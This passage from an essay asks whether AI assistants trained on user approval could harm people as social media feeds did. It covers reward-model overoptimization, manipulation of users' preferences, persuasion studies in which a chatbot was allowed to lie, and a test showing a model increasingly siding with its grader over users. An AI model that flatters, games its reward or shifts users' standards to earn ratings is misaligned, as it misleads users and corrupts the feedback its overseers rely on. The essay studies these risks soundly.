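| Revenue | Companies can sell finished work, but also more revealing advertising data | Depends on the product | Current products and company statements |
| Richness of feedback | Users can explain what they wanted and report how it went | Weaker, unless the system shapes what they report | Experiments on reward models |
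| Ability to model long-run interests | The system can predict what a user will later be glad of | Unclear | One study of whether models side with their grader |

### How far a proxy can be pushed

A more capable assistant can search more widely for an answer that people will approve of. A simple model of this search gives each answer a benefit to the user and an error, which is the amount by which people overrate or underrate it:

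approval = benefit + error

Suppose an answer's approval is its benefit plus an error, and the two are independent, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval, its expected approval is about 3.55 and its expected benefit about 1.77. On average, people overrate that answer by half its approval, but it is still far better than a typical answer. Choosing from 1,000 answers raises the expected benefit to 2.29.

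Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case:

expected benefit = approval × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

If the error had an SD of 3, only a tenth of the winner's approval would be benefit, or 0.79 points for the best of 100. The benefit would still grow with stronger selection, so an imperfect proxy alone is not enough to make stronger optimization harmful.

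Two changes to the model can make it harmful. In the first, one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a confident false claim that nobody checks, which adds 10 points to approval and nothing to benefit. In the second, the error comes from flattery, and each point of approval that flattery adds reduces the user's benefit by two points. The table shows the expected benefit of the answer with the highest approval.

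| Answers to choose from | Independent error | Rare trick | Costly flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | −1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 | −1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 | −2.29 |

Flattery that makes answers less beneficial does harm from the start, so a developer who measured benefit directly could catch it early. The rare trick for winning approval is more worrying in a far more capable assistant. A search through 100 answers seldom finds the trick, so tests at that level would look reassuring, but a search through 1,000 finds it 63% of the time, and the benefit falls.

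The trick is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, as they are for incomes. With a heavy tail, a wider search keeps finding bigger errors, until almost all of the top answers' approval comes from error. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent this failure. Some policies can still earn arbitrarily high reward while doing people almost no more good than the starting model did. If the error has a light tail and is independent of benefit, the same penalty allows benefit to grow without limit.

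Gao and colleagues observed a rise and fall of this kind in experiments with models based on GPT-3. Human ratings are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people. The researchers used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models as proxies, then optimized answers against the proxies. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, that score followed the formula

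true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures the distance from the starting model and grows slowly with n, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, a developer would have to pick the best of about five million to lose the whole gain.

Independent bell-curve error can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were less prone to this failure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise treats the turning point as dependent on the number of human comparisons. *Scaling Laws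 for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train an assistant directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

The 2022 results are mildly reassuring about whether greater capability makes the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. But both models are tiny by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They also treated the large reward model's judgment as the truth, so the results leave out cases where people misjudge what is good for them.

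A proxy can also fail because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

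Suppose the two rewarded attributes start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing start at 7 each. As the system shifts attention towards the rewarded pair, the total rises from 16 to a peak of 20, when all four stand at 5. If the system continues, the rewarded pair reach about 7.1 each while diversity and wellbeing fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. The designers' measure counts only the rewarded pair, so it rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. A weak optimizer might stop near the peak, but a strong one would continue until diversity and wellbeing reached zero.

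Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off. The conditions are roughly that getting more of one good must eventually require giving up too much of another, and that at least one neglected good can fall a long way. They propose repeatedly revising the objective towards whatever people currently value most, before the system has moved far. YouTube did something similar when it replaced clicks with watch time. The remedy works only while people can notice what they are losing and still change the objective, and a faster system gives them less time to do so.

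Even a small mistake in the objective can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate step toward a goal. If the system can collect that reward repeatedly, it may score highest by never reaching the goal. An assistant rewarded for making people feel understood while it solved their problems could likewise learn to prolong the conversation.

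### Changing what the user believes

Unlike a feed, an assistant can argue with its user and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On a 100-point scale, elite debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers who had raised money for the charity professionally.

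The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters they had coached to compete against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones.

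People may give an assistant higher approval ratings when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could move belief in both directions. Participants who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard arguments against it, and they ended up trusting AI more. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings would pick the one that spread false beliefs.

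*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behavior as well as opinion. But the effects of a single conversation fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the initial change remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

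People talk to an assistant repeatedly, which could renew the effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Some people may have heard few of the covert chatbot's arguments because the subject rarely came up, but a biased assistant would have the same limitation in ordinary use.

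*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence. Models told to argue for a side were persuasive, but their ordinary informational answers had no measurable effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies now had a superhuman persuader, its influence should be visible, and he finds no evidence of such influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside a paid study would sit through a 14-minute argument with a machine.

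These experiments test a somewhat different danger from the one approval optimization creates. Their chatbots had instructions to change people's minds, whereas an assistant trained on ratings will more often get higher ratings by agreeing with people. Persuasion would help it mainly when it needed to convince someone that a poor answer was good. The results of Costello and colleagues are the most relevant to that case, and they suggest that a capable model could succeed.

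### When the user's standards change

In the trials of agreeable chatbots, researchers could detect harm by asking participants how they were doing. A far more capable assistant might change the standards by which users judge it or their own lives. Ratings and surveys could then stay high however badly things went. Social media has no close parallel. A feed may alter people's tastes, as Russell argues, but it can't talk a user out of a complaint, and people who left Facebook could still report that their month had gone better.

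*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man called Bob. He doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100. But seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then score each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, whether showing him ten is better than doing nothing depends on whether it is judged by his original preferences or his changed ones.

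| Whose judgment counts | Score for ten conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Bob at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 |

A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three chances to show him something. Asking him only at the end makes the influence look even better, because his final rating leaves out his original objection. This weakens the case for delayed ratings. They help when a user needs time to find out how advice worked, but they mislead if the assistant has used that time to change what the user counts as success.

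Relying on Bob's original judgment would protect him, but it would also hold people to views they might have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while still endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns. Therapy and education are meant to influence people, so a ban on all influence would remove much of an assistant's value.

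The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of them allows the system to act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, that system would do nothing. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to change people but creates others. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust later, so a system must plan further ahead to take the lost trust into account.

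These examples show that the incentive exists, but experiments are needed to measure how far real preferences move. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang, et al., 2026) revisits a four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI. Participants were asked whether they would choose AI, a person, or both to talk about personal matters. Over the trial, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

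Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and 9.5 points among those free to choose, but it did not rise among people assigned to impersonal ones. At the outset, 32% of the personal group and 20% of the impersonal group already favored AI. Random assignment rarely produces so large a gap, and the researchers adjusted for it. People whose feelings the chatbot validated more often were also more likely to choose AI afterward, though people who confided more would have received more validation.

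A five-minute conversation with an AI can change whom people say they want to talk to. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Afterward, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. The shift also occurred among people who had initially asked for a human.

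Some of this growing preference for AI is ordinary learning. Participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected, which gave them reason to use it again. But in the month-long trial, people assigned to personal topics also ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose freely, so preferring AI more doesn't guarantee that it is helping. The trial is evidence that preferences can change, but not yet that an assistant can leave people unable to recognize a loss, because participants still reported their loneliness on the questionnaire.

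To detect such a loss, researchers would need measures that depend less on the user's opinion, such as hours of sleep, unpaid debts, time spent with friends, or the judgment of relatives who don't use the assistant. They could also compare users with a randomly assigned group without the assistant, whose standards it had not altered. Someone would still have to decide which differences counted as losses, because a person who is content seeing fewer friends may have been misled or may simply have changed.

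### Rivals, revenue and feedback

An assistant is useful even if none of its user's friends have it, so it is less likely to create the kind of collective trap that researchers found with TikTok. This weakens the precedent, but a very capable assistant could be hard to leave for another reason. If it has stored years of a user's plans, medical history and private worries, switching would mean starting again with an assistant that has none of that information. A rival can overcome this more easily than it can overcome a network of friends, provided users can take their records with them.

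The different ways companies earn money from assistants create different incentives. OpenAI sells subscriptions and shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, shares Hitzig's concern about advertising that draws on what people tell a chatbot. Belli asks what advertisement a chatbot will show to someone who has just confided a secret for the first time.

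Subscriptions reward companies for making an assistant useful, but also for making users attached to it, because a user who can't bear to leave pays as reliably as one who gets good help. Meta and Chai have trained character chatbots directly on signs of engagement, and OpenAI tracks how often people return.

Greater capability should widen these differences. A company can charge for an assistant that does a day's programming, and the customer can check whether the program runs. It can also sell a companion to customers who pay to feel understood, but nobody can check whether the companion understands them in the same way. The social media precedent fits the companion much better than the programming assistant, even if the same model powers both.

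Better feedback is one of the stronger reasons to expect assistants to do less harm than feeds. A click doesn't show why a person clicked, but a user can tell an assistant that its advice was too cautious, or come back a month later and explain what went wrong. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the assistant changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final true score in proportion to the logarithm of k, so going from one round to ten would help about as much as going from ten to a hundred. But fresh feedback would not remove noise present in every round.

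People's explanations are also biased. When researchers ranked Twitter posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry but leaned towards the users' own political side. The assistant may also have influenced the user, which would make even rich feedback less reliable.

### Understanding people without serving them

Defenders of assistants can hope that a more capable model will predict what its user will be glad of in a year and advise them accordingly. But Russell worried that a system that understood people would also be better at manipulating them. Whether a model gives such advice or manipulates its user depends on what it learned to pursue in training.

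Højmark and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They train a model on invented documents until it believes that its grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another, then observe which it follows. Teaching the model only about the grader would give an ambiguous result, because a model that learned its grader favored a certain programming style might adopt it to earn reward or because it assumed users liked that style too.

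The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. So further training made this model more inclined to please whatever scored it, much like the "Sycophants" in Cotra's analogy. This was a single run, and released models also go through safety training, so the result doesn't establish how current assistants behave. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model that understands people better will use that understanding to benefit them.

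### Safeguards and how far people have tried them

Developers could ask for ratings after users have had time to reflect. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this would correct for much of the early enthusiasm for warm chatbots, but the researchers did not train a model on the later ratings. OpenAI promised in 2025 to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A developer could reduce the problem that Bob illustrates by recording what users want before they start, asking them again months later, and favoring answers that satisfy both sets of preferences. That would exclude some good advice that changes a person's mind, but it would make it harder for an assistant to succeed by lowering its user's standards.

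Wellbeing tests would compare people's lives under two versions of an assistant before a company released either to everyone. Such trials are possible, since researchers have already assigned people warmer or colder chatbots for a month and paid people to give up ChatGPT. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, a company would need about 6,300 people in each group. That is a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and companies already run A/B tests. The bigger problem is delay, since a month is a long time between model releases and may still be too short for harm to develop. Companies would also need to monitor rare crises separately.

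Social media companies have repeatedly made outside audits harder. Belli recounts that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising in 2021, that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to platform data. Chatbots are harder to audit than social media because outsiders can collect public posts but not private chats, which only the user and the company see. Researchers therefore depend on users to donate their conversations or on the company to cooperate, as OpenAI did for the trial with MIT.

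The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on companies to test and report on themselves. Belli would prefer something closer to European food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take samples. Regulators would then have to define how much flattery or dependence is unsafe, which is harder than setting a limit for bacteria.

Researchers have had some success with safeguards against AI persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were persuaded less when a notice told them, before a conversation about British policy, that the chatbot intended to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson also helped. Hackenburg and colleagues report that merely labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to reduce its effect. Costello and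 colleagues greatly weakened their chatbot's case for conspiracy theories by instructing it to use only accurate information. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for conspiracy theories.

These measures suit a chatbot instructed to persuade. An assistant that has learned to flatter people from millions of ratings has no such instruction to disclose, and its developers may not know that it flatters. An accuracy rule would catch false praise of a business plan's finances, but an assistant can also flatter by choosing which true things to mention.

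Developers can also limit how hard they optimize, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for doing so. The most familiar, which developers already use, is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. Stopping early helps if developers know when the true score peaks, and to find that point they need a measure of benefit that the assistant's training has not already made unreliable.
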